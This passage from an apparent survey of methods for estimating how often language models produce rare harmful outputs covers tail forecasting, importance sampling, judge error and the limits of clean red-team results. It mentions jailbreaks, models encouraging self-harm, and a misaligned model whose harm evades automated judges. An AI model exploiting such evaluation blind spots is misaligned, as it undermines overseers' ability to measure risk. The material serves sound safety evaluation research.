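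Whether splitting or quadratic logit decomposition did better depended on how the score penalised underestimates. Wu and Hilton had mainly used the Itakura–Saito loss,

r − ln r − 1,

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate 100 times too low has a loss of 94, while one 100 times too high has a loss of only 3.6.

Suppose one method's estimates are always ten times too high, while another's are exact for 95% of targets and 100 times too low for the rest. Their average losses are 1.4 and 4.7, so the first method scores better. Squared error in the logarithm penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally and gives 5.3 and 1.1, so the second method scores better.

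The same reversal occurred in the experiments, where splitting had the lower squared logarithmic error on all three models, but quadratic logit decomposition had the lower Itakura–Saito loss because its estimates tend to be too high. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that has an adjustable penalty for underestimates and stays finite when the estimate is zero.

A safety case could not rely on this tendency to overestimate, because it seems to come from a false independence assumption and might not appear on another model. The benchmark is also imprecise for its rarest targets. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion prompts contain only about four failures, so the "true" value has a standard error of about 48%.

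### Estimating without samples

Researchers can sometimes calculate a rare-event probability from a network's weights without running any inputs through it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did this for simple networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*.

The algorithm describes the activations in each layer by their cumulants. The first two orders are the means and the covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The inputs are standard normal, so their cumulants are known exactly. The algorithm calculates how each layer changes the cumulants, approximating where necessary, until it reaches the output.

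In one test, the networks had four hidden layers of 256 units, and the rare event was an output unit's value exceeding 3. Using about as much computation as 5,700 random samples, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30%. Random sampling with the same computation would find no events 99% of the time. The method remained more accurate than the alternatives down to probabilities of about two in 100 million.

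The method relies on the weights being random and doesn't account for the structure that training gives them. The team suggests handling the structured and random parts of trained weights separately, but has not yet developed a way to do this. Depth is another difficulty, as the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling with eight hidden layers. The method also needs a formula for the input distribution, and real prompts don't have one.

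### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works with large commercial models and does not need a formula for the prompt distribution. Each prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model nearly always refuses can still have a small elicitation probability. The method measures this probability for each prompt in a test set and uses the highest values to forecast the highest probability among the many more prompts in a deployment.

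The forecast uses extreme value theory, which hydrologists also use to predict floods larger than any on record. The theory's main result concerns the largest of many independent draws. If its distribution settles into a stable shape after suitable rescaling, that shape belongs to one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the share of prompts above a high score falls exponentially. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

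ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that, for high scores,

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is therefore

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

The method fits a straight line in ln n to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it to the size of the deployment. The line implies that −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks as a power of n.

For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast elicitation probability for the worst prompt is then about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

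The line also gives a failure probability across prompts. If a prompt counts as a failure when it produces a harmful answer at least half the time, the failure probability is 1/n, where n is the number of prompts at which the forecast reaches 50%. Prompts with low elicitation probabilities still matter in large deployments. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

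### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using another model to write up to 100,000 prompts for each. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes one run per prompt. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

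The Gumbel method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but some large misses raised the average error to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

The forecasts were much closer for multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, with an average error of about 15%. A smaller experiment sampled full answers. In some cases, the larger set contained prompts that worked more than half the time, although the test set contained none. The method predicted 75% of these cases.

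The deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the test sets, because checking a forecast requires measuring the larger set too. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts but have not tested it at that scale. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) later applied the method but extrapolated much less far, using 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts to forecast the other 70%.

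### Kinds of prompt that the test set lacks

The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that the test set is large enough to show how the tail behaves. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses an especially effective kind of jailbreak. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten. The line would then be fitted only to ordinary prompts, and the forecast could be far too low.

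In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050.

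They also show that when the tail really is a straight line, the usual fitting method tends to give forecasts that are too high. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. An analyst can't rely on this bias as a safety margin, because a missing kind of prompt can easily outweigh it. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work, so their forecasts have no upper confidence bound.

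Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest risk scores follow the line more closely, instead of changing the forecasting method. A version of this training designed to alter the model as little as possible improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of toxic prompts, but it still requires examples of the rare prompts.

### Confidence intervals for conversations

Independent sampling gives a confidence bound and can cover whole conversations. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) introduced a framework for this, C3LLM, in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* They note that a benchmark of 20 attacks with five questions each tests only 20 conversations, although the same 100 questions can form 10 billion sequences. C3LLM defines a probability distribution over such sequences and tests a random sample.

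The framework links questions with similar meanings in a network. One distribution samples questions at random, while another follows the links so that consecutive questions are related. A third adapts to the model's replies, favouring questions closer to a harmful goal after an answer and milder ones after a refusal. A second language model judges whether any reply was catastrophic. Each conversation starts afresh, so results are independent across conversations even when the questions within one are related.

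*Lumos* (2025), a programming framework for certifying language models, implements one of these tests with Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are valid for any number of independent pass-or-fail results. If 80 of 100 conversations fail, the 95% interval runs from 71% to 87%. Wang and colleagues reported lower bounds of up to 70% for the worst model. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier were the safest models they tested, while Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risks.

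A high lower bound is strong evidence that a model is unsafe under the chosen distribution, but a safety case needs a low upper bound. C3LLM needs as many runs to establish a low upper bound as any other crude random sampling method. If 100 conversations produce no failures, the upper end of the interval is still 3.6%. The bound also applies only to conversations that the testers built from selected questions, and nobody knows how often ordinary users have such conversations.

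## How are rare harmful outputs estimated for a single prompt?

Chatbots usually draw each token at random from the probabilities that the model computes, so the same prompt can get a different answer every time. Each prompt therefore has some probability of producing a harmful answer, which Jones and colleagues called its elicitation probability. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, a test that samples only one answer will almost certainly miss the harmful one.

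*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measured how much a single try can miss. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT to five small open models, without any jailbreak. They first took one greedy answer per request, in which the model always picks the likeliest token, and then drew 10,000 random answers. A second language model acted as judge and scored each answer from 0 to 1, with 0.75 or more counting as harmful. These are the shares of requests that got at least one harmful answer:

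| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers sampled per request can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 answers per request, but to more requests beyond that. But this kind of test takes more than three million answers per model.

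### Exact weights for whole answers

Importance sampling can reduce that number if the analyst has a suitable proposal, in this case a version of the model that is likelier to produce harm. The analyst also needs the probability of each answer under both versions, which the models themselves supply. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer with T tokens is

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

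The analyst generates an answer with the altered model, then runs the original model over the same text to get its probability for each token. For each of the answer's T tokens, the analyst divides the original model's probability by the altered model's. The importance weight is the product of these ratios, and it is exact for the chosen prompt and sampling settings.

Because the weight is a product, small differences compound over a long answer. Suppose two harmful answers are each 200 tokens long, and the altered version makes every token of the first 5% more likely than the original does and every token of the second 5% less likely. The first answer has a weight of about 1/17,000 and the second a weight of about 29,000, so the second counts about 500 million times as much as the first.

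Angell and colleagues limit the weights by blending the original model's probabilities into the altered version's at every token. This resembles Hesterberg's defensive mixture, but it limits the weights less tightly for long answers. With a 10% share of the original model, each token can multiply the weight by at most 10, but over 200 tokens the weight could still reach 10²⁰⁰. Drawing one answer in ten entirely from the original model would cap the weight of the whole answer at 10.

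### A 10- to 20-fold saving

The team used the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests to choose one proposal distribution for each model, then drew 1,000 answers to every request from that proposal. The estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 crude samples. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than crude sampling, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

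This is only a rough estimate of each probability. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, an estimate from 10,000 crude answers has a coefficient of variation of about 100%, and an estimate from 500 weighted answers equivalent to 10,000 crude ones is no more precise. The comparison also left out requests with no failures in the crude sample, so the remaining reference values at that probability are on average 58% too high. Some estimates, down to 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, are far too low to confirm or refute with 10,000 crude answers.

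Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two models flattered the user or made up facts in reply to leading but harmless questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as crude sampling at every sample size. It helped most with flattery, the rarer behavior.

### The effect of rewording a request

An estimate for one prompt applies only to its exact wording. Another model, Grok-3, wrote 25 ordinary rewordings for each of 309 of the 313 requests, none of them meant to trick the model being tested. Rewording often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For a request to Llama-3.1-8B about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the most harmful rewording.

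The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but ordinary sampling confirmed that rewording a request can make a harmful answer more likely. For each of 100 requests, the team drew 100 new answers to the original wording and 100 to the wording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

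A set of prompts says more about deployment than any single one. If Q is the failure probability of a randomly drawn prompt, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a failure probability above τ is

1 − P(Q ≤ τ)ⁿ.

If one prompt in 1,000 has a failure probability above 10%, a batch of 2,000 prompts has an 86% chance of containing at least one. Angell and colleagues took P(Q ≤ τ) directly from the 30% of rewordings they had set aside for evaluation, rather than using extreme value theory to extend the tail of Q beyond the observed prompts. Their forecasts were close to the actual values for the other 70%.

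This test was easy because the team apparently split the rewordings at random. Nearly every request would have had versions in both sets, so the "unseen" prompts were mostly new wordings of familiar requests. Without a fitted tail, the formula also can't account for prompts more dangerous than any in the evaluation set.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

Checking a method at much lower probabilities requires events whose true probability is known. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) mostly used the appearance of a particular token somewhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. At each step, the model computes the probability of every token in its vocabulary, including those it does not draw. Each ordinary run can therefore contribute the sum of the target token's probabilities at every step until it first appears, much like conditional Monte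 Carlo. With about a million runs, this method estimated the probability of one such event at 4 × 10⁻⁹, with a standard error below 1%. Counting appearances instead would take about 25 billion runs for a standard error of 10%.

The team then estimated the same probabilities by importance sampling, counting only whether the token appeared. The proposal was a copy of the model, trained to produce the token more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The penalty is meant to prevent under-coverage, in which the copy learns a few easy ways to produce the token and misses others that are common in the original model.

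The experiments covered 319 events, with probabilities down to about 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 Small (120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). For 50-token texts from GPT-2 and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, about 1,100 samples were typically enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with about 92 million for crude sampling. Training the copy offset much of this advantage, but even counting the training, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as crude sampling.

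Yang and colleagues measured accuracy by the 95th percentile of the error in orders of magnitude. With only 128 samples after training, this was about 1.2 for GPT-2 events rarer than 10⁻⁷, so one estimate in 20 was wrong by a factor of about 15 or more. They avoided the usual squared relative error because it hardly penalises underestimates. An estimate of zero scores 1, while one ten times too high scores 81. For one token with a probability near 10⁻¹⁰, the estimates were the worst and mostly too low, yet by squared error this token showed the largest improvement over crude sampling.

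The gains were smaller for more complicated events. When three words had to appear in a set order, the method needed up to 2,090 times fewer samples than crude sampling, but it was at most 35 times as efficient once training was included. When the words could appear in any order, these figures fell to 196 and 11, because the copy had to cover every order. For the most common combinations, training took far more computation than crude sampling would have.

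The training can work without examples of the event, but it needs a graded signal that points towards it. For a single token, the signal is the token's own probability. For an AI agent that deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding delete commands in general, since the failure can't happen without one. The signal can also reward harmless cases, because the final count excludes them. But if the signal misses one way of failing, the copy may rarely fail in that way, and the estimate will probably be too low without any sign of this in the weights.

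### Rewriting one text many times

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, borrowed from physics, that works without altering the model. Each step cuts the text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to its score. Because the original model writes every ending, its token probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule for texts of fixed length, so the analyst needs only the texts and their scores.

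The team repeated this with preferences for extreme scores that ranged from weak to strong, and combined the results into an estimate of the original distribution. They tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, and asked how often its text would be very hard to read or have an unusually high or low probability. With about 400 million generated tokens per question, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could with the same number of tokens.

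Among the rare texts sampled, some of the hardest to read repeated a syllable dozens of times, and the model gave these texts a surprisingly high probability. Doubling the length of the chains changed some tail estimates by nearly their own size, but Dorman and colleagues think those estimates probably have the right order of magnitude.

Yang and colleagues object that nobody has independent values for these tails. They ran the method on five of their own events, with about 1.4 times the computation that their method needed, including training:

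| True probability | Score-guided rewriting | Trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Yang and colleagues warn that the chains can pass a standard convergence check without reaching the event. That is a serious weakness, but the comparison is small and comes from the developers of the competing method. They used the same range of preferences for every event, and stronger preferences might have found more. They did, however, use the kind of smoothly varying score that Dorman and colleagues recommend for such events.

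### Moving effort between partial answers

Weighted ensemble sampling, another method from physics, also keeps the original model and resembles the splitting methods used for particle shields. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted it as follows:

1. Start N answers to the same prompt, each with a weight of 1/N, and let the model write the first few tokens of each.
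2. Sort the partial answers into groups that seem to have similar chances of ending in harm.
3. Give every group about the same number of places. Fill them by drawing from the group's partial answers with probabilities proportional to their weights, and divide the group's total weight equally among the places.
4. Let the model continue each copy independently, and repeat until the answers are complete.
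5. Add up the weights of the harmful answers.

Suppose 98 of 100 partial answers look harmless and two look dangerous. Each group gets 50 places, so each harmless-looking answer has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196 and each dangerous-looking one has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five of the dangerous-looking copies end in harm and no others do, the estimated failure probability is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

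The estimate is unbiased no matter how badly the analyst groups the answers. In a group with total weight W and n places, a partial answer of weight w fills nw/W places on average. Each copy has weight W/n, so the copies' total weight is on average w, the same as the partial answer's original weight. The original model writes every continuation, so nothing else needs correcting.

Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise. In one test, TinyStories-33M's continuation of a story had a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ of turning toxic. With 14,336 samples per study, grouping by the toxicity score alone was only 0.38 times as efficient as crude sampling, and random grouping only 0.18 times. The score provides little information during the first few words, before anything toxic has appeared. The best version grouped early text by the model's activations and later text by the score, and was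 about 2.2 times as efficient as crude sampling.

Even then, the estimates varied between studies by 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than the probability itself. But only about 3% of the estimates were zero, whereas about 84% of crude studies of that size would find no failures. Liu and colleagues also ran Angell and colleagues' method with the same number of samples. Its estimates varied by 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, more than the 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ expected from crude sampling, so it showed no improvement over crude sampling in this setting. However, Liu and colleagues were testing a competitor's method on a different model, and a few large weights can dominate this measure of variation.

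On Llama-3.1-8B, the three published examples had failure probabilities between 0.25% and 4%, which are high enough for crude sampling to measure. For requests about disinformation, the average estimate from five weighted ensemble studies of 1,024 samples each was 14% below the reference probability of 2.6%. The average from five crude sampling studies of that size would typically be within about 9% of the reference. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well the method would estimate rare harm in a larger model.

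Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold in another story and reused the old samples. The change raised the true failure probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Estimates from the versions that used activations were within about 2% of the new value on average. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low, because its proposal concentrated on the narrower kind of harm and rarely produced the kinds that the new definition added.

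### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit path extrapolation also starts from a version of the model with weaker safety training. It blends that version's logits with the original model's in varying proportions, measures how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extends the trend to the original model, without using importance weights. If the compliance rate is 10% when the original's share is 40%, and 1% when its share is 60%, a straight line on a logarithmic scale gives an estimate of 0.01% for the original alone.

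In a test on Qwen 3 4B, the method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than crude sampling and did better than importance sampling. The task was to take requests the model had refused 100 times in a row and identify which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. Ranking requests is easier than measuring their failure probabilities, so the saving does not carry over directly to estimating those probabilities.

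The method assumes that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls in a straight line once the rate is below 50%. The experiments supported this, but no theorem guarantees it. Suppose the original model fails in one way once in 100,000 answers and in another way once in a million, while the less safe version fails only in the second way. Extending the trend would then give an estimate of about one in a million, which is 11 times too low. An importance sampling proposal can miss a type of failure in the same way.

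### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Guidance towards failure | Rarest event checked against a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Weights | Examples of the behaviour | About 10⁻⁴ |
| Trained copy (Yang and colleagues) | Weights | A graded training signal | About 10⁻⁹ |
| Score-guided rewriting (Dorman and colleagues) | Ability to continue a partial text | A score that changes gradually | About 10⁻⁵ |
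| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Ability to continue a partial text; activations help | A graded score | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Logit path extrapolation | Logits of both versions | A less safe version of the model | About 10⁻⁵ |

Developers have all of this access to their own models, while outside testers of a commercial model often have only its finished answers. The method with the best results at very low probabilities was also tested on the events that were simplest to detect, since a program can check without error whether a token appears, whereas identifying harm usually requires a judge.

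### Errors of automated judges

With a fallible judge, these methods estimate the chance that the judge flags an answer. Importance weights correct for the altered sampling but not for the judge's mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relation between the true and the judged rate. Applied to harmful answers, it is

flagged rate = p × s + (1 − p) × a,

where p is the true failure probability, s is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and a is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake.

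When harm is rare, the second term dominates. If p is 10⁻⁴, s is 90% and a is 0.1%, the judge flags 0.109% of answers, about 11 times the true rate, and about 92% of the flagged answers are harmless.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates s and a from answers that people have labelled, then solves the equation for p. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit instead. It tests whether p is below a limit α by comparing the flagged rate with a + (s − a)α. In the example, a limit of 10⁻⁴ becomes a flagged rate of 0.109%, while a model that never causes harm would have a flagged rate of 0.100%. The analyst would need about a million labelled harmless answers to measure a with enough precision to tell these rates apart, so saving model runs this way would require a huge labelling task.

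False alarms matter even more when a single flagged answer counts as a failure, as in the repeated-sampling test at the start of this section. If a judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests after 10,000 tries each. The 17.9% result for Olmo-3-7B limits any uniform false-alarm rate on its answers to about one in 50,000, but other models could have a different rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) took jailbreak success rates calculated as in published work and corrected them for the share of flagged answers that were really harmful. In one case, an attack that makes many attempts and keeps any success fell from the highest success rate to the lowest.

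The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first. People can also check every flagged answer, which removes false alarms and is much less work than labelling a million harmless ones. This check does not find the harmful answers that the judge missed. If the judge misses a random 10% of them, the estimate is only 10% too low, but if it overlooks a whole category of harm, the estimate could be too low by any amount. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that evades detection, and none of these methods would count it.

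## Can a red team that finds nothing bound the failure rate?

Red teams look for failures on purpose, so a search that finds none may be stronger evidence of safety than the same number of ordinary conversations. Whether it supports a numerical bound depends on how much more likely the search was than ordinary use to hit each possible failure, including failures nobody has thought of.

### The largest weight on any possible failure

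Suppose a red team makes N independent attempts, drawn from a search distribution g, and none produces a failure. Let s be the search's failure rate, the chance that an attempt drawn from g produces a failure. By the same argument as for 59 clean runs, s is below about 3/N with 95% confidence.

If f is the usage distribution and F the failure region, the failure probability in use is

p = ∫_F f(x) dx = ∫_F w(x) g(x) dx ≤ W × s,

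where w(x) = f(x)/g(x) is the importance weight and W is its largest value anywhere in F. With 95% confidence, therefore,

p < (3/N) × W.

If every possible failure is at least k times as likely under the search as in use, W is at most 1/k, and the clean search is worth k times as many ordinary tests. An average advantage of k is not enough, because the system's only failures might be the ones that the search was least likely to reach. These are the bounds for N = 10,000:

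| What the team knows about its search | W | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| It draws from ordinary use | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Every possible failure is at least 100 times likelier than in use | 1/100 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% of attempts come from ordinary use, the rest from an unknown distribution | up to 10 | 3 × 10⁻³ |
| Nothing | unknown | none |
| It can never produce some possible failure | infinite | none |

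The third row is Hesterberg's defensive mixture again, and its bound is the one the 1,000 ordinary attempts would give alone. More attempts would not help in the last row. For example, a team that writes only in English could make a million attempts without testing a failure that requires a prompt in Zulu.

The second row, where W is 1/100, assumes that at least 99% of use never leads to a failure. Probabilities sum to 1, so the inputs that a search makes at least 100 times likelier can make up at most 1% of use, and every failure would have to be among them.

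### Searching one part of ordinary use

A team that cannot make this claim can bound the failure rate for each kind of use separately. Suppose that questions about dangerous chemicals make up 1% of use. The team draws 10,000 of them at random, in proportion to how often users ask them, and gets no failures. The failure rate for these questions is then below 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, so they contribute less than 3 × 10⁻⁶ to the overall failure probability.

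The remaining 99% of use needs its own bound. If 10,000 ordinary tests there are also clean, the formula from Bishop and Povyakalo gives an overall upper bound of 3 × 0.99/10,000, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴. Lowering this to 3 × 10⁻⁶ would take 990,000 clean tests outside the chemical questions. Together with the 10,000 tests on chemical questions, that makes a million, as many as plain random testing would need. Dividing use this way saves tests only if some other argument shows that the rest of use is safe.

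*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes a similar use of existing tests, reweighting each class of test cases by its modelled share of real operation. Like the textbook bound for random sampling, its confidence interval has zero width when no test fails, so a team in that position would need a bound like Bishop and Povyakalo's instead.

### How well searches cover real failures

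Most red teams don't know W because they know neither distribution well. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public lists of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. Requests within the lists were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is weak evidence of whether the lists resemble real attacks, since the queries came from ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

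Measuring coverage directly requires a large sample of true failures. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) obtained one by drawing a billion short answers from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, 50 million for each of 20 prompts. It then tested methods of building a sampler, an altered version of the model that produces a given behaviour at least 10% of the time. Simple text rules identified the behaviours, such as using a swear word. Across the 21 test cases, the behaviours' probabilities in the original model ranged from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹.

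Xun and colleagues measured coverage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as Chatterjee and Diaconis did, but compared the true failures only with the sampler's answers that also show the behaviour. The divergence is infinite if the sampler can never produce some true failure, so they capped each answer's contribution at 50 to prevent one such answer from determining the score.

For one prompt, which asked what "get sandbagged" means, the original model swore in about 56 answers per million. A system prompt selected from many candidates raised the rate to at least 10%, but its divergence was 25.1. This implies that a typical profane answer from the original model was at least four million times less likely with the system prompt, so the largest weight, W, must be at least four million.

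The prompted version would still reveal that this model swears, since that version produces many profane answers of its own. But if only the kinds of answer typical of the original model counted as failures, the search would almost never produce one, so finding none would be very weak evidence that failures are rare.

Training a sampler on true failures did much better, with a divergence of 3.1. Under this sampler, a typical failure was between 80 and 800 times more likely than under the original model. But building it took 3.7 million model runs, and the same number of ordinary runs would have found about 200 failures. Xun and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested was both efficient and faithful to the true failures. Even the trained sampler's divergence is an average, so it does not limit the weight of the worst-covered failure.

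### Searches that learn from earlier attempts

A good red team changes its approach after each attempt, so its attempts are not independent. The upper bound of 3/(kN) still holds if, at every step and whatever has happened so far, each possible failure is at least k times as likely to be the next attempt as it is to occur in use. Each attempt then finds a failure with probability at least kp, so the chance that N attempts find none is at most (1 − kp)^N.

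Without such a guarantee, a long search may amount to very few trials. Suppose a red team picks one of two themes at random and follows it for 10,000 attempts. One theme never produces a failure, while 1% of attempts on the other produce one. The average failure rate is 0.5% per attempt, but half of all searches find nothing, and the 3/N formula would put the rate below 0.03%. If the team instead made 20 fresh starts of 500 attempts each, choosing a theme at random each time, the chance of finding nothing would be about one in a million.

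Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial must start again with a different person or random seed and no information from the first. If twenty such campaigns found no failures, we could say with 95% confidence that another campaign of the same kind has less than a 14% chance of finding one. This bounds the red team's success rate, not the rate of failures in use.

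Fixed lists of prompts can have a milder version of this problem, because many of the prompts come from the same templates. In one of Kaur's examples, each template supplies 25 prompts and the correlation between their results is 0.1. A thousand prompts then provide about as much information as 290 independent ones.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that the usual calculation, which assumes independent tests, closely approximates a cautious one that allows for doubts about independence. The dependence it considers makes a clean run likely even when a program misses its reliability target. But the result depends on the analyst's prior beliefs about the tests, and an adaptive red team's attempts depend on each other by design.

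Ecologists can correct for adaptive sampling with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each observation by its probability of being sampled. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests developing similar corrections for automated software tests. If a search finds no failures, however, there are none to reweight, so the estimate would be zero.

The failure rate from an adaptive search is hard to interpret even when the search finds failures. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system in which one model writes tests, a second responds, and a third judges the result. The system first covers a range of risks, then concentrates on those that have produced failures. It found higher failure rates than a fixed set of prompts did for every model where the two could be compared. Zhang and colleagues caution that these rates do not estimate how often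 failures occur in deployment, and that the choice of writer and judge affects what the system finds.

### What a discovered failure proves

A red team that confirms even one failure can put a lower bound on the failure rate if it knows how often that input occurs in use and how often the system fails on it. For example, if a prompt makes up one in a million real prompts and leads to a harmful answer 10% of the time, the overall failure probability is at least 10⁻⁷. Other failures can only add to this figure, so the bound holds even if the team has missed some.

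Importance sampling gives a lower bound in the same way. The estimate is never negative, and its expected value is at most p even if the search cannot reach some failures. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 20p in at most 5% of studies. Dividing the estimate by 20 gives a 95% lower confidence bound that holds for any proposal distribution, provided the weights are correct and the judge produces no false positives. No such rule gives an upper bound, because missed failures can make the estimate too low by any factor.

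Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, uses a lower bound to guide its search for rare behaviours. According to 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the lab, the propensity bound (PRBO) is a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet criteria written in ordinary language. In its simplest form, for a fixed prompt and a yes-or-no behaviour S, the argument uses a proposal model q that writes only responses showing the behaviour. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

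ln p(S) ≥ average of ln[p(y)/q(y)] over responses y drawn from q.

Suppose a model has two possible harmful answers to a prompt, each with probability one in a million. A proposal that always produces the first answer gives a lower bound of one in a million, which is half the true rate. A proposal that produces both equally often gives the true rate of two in a million, and a 90:10 split gives about 1.4 in a million. The log of the bound is below ln p(S) by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the true distribution of failures. A bad proposal therefore lowers the bound, which can exceed the true rate only through random error in estimating the average.

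In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on Transluce's work, Schwettmann explains why such a bound is useful in training. Transluce trains models to write prompts that elicit a chosen behaviour, but when the behaviour is rare, the models get almost no reward. The propensity bound gives a smoother training signal. The trained models found ordinary-seeming prompts that led widely used open models to encourage self-harm.

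The bound applies only to the prompts that the search produces. Schwettmann notes that these techniques do not show how likely such situations are in the real world, and that estimating that likelihood requires real user data or realistic simulated users. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It used automated search to compile a catalogue of more than 1,300 behaviour patterns from six open models, then estimated each behaviour's rate by sampling many new responses to the prompts found. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses and others in nearly all of them, but these rates are for prompts that a user might never send.

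A lower bound also fails if the judge wrongly counts harmless answers as failures, and a search can make this more likely by finding the judge's mistakes. An early version of Chowdhury and colleagues' judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as a recommendation to self-harm. They revised the criteria until the judge consistently agreed with human reviewers.

### Kaur's measure of a clean result

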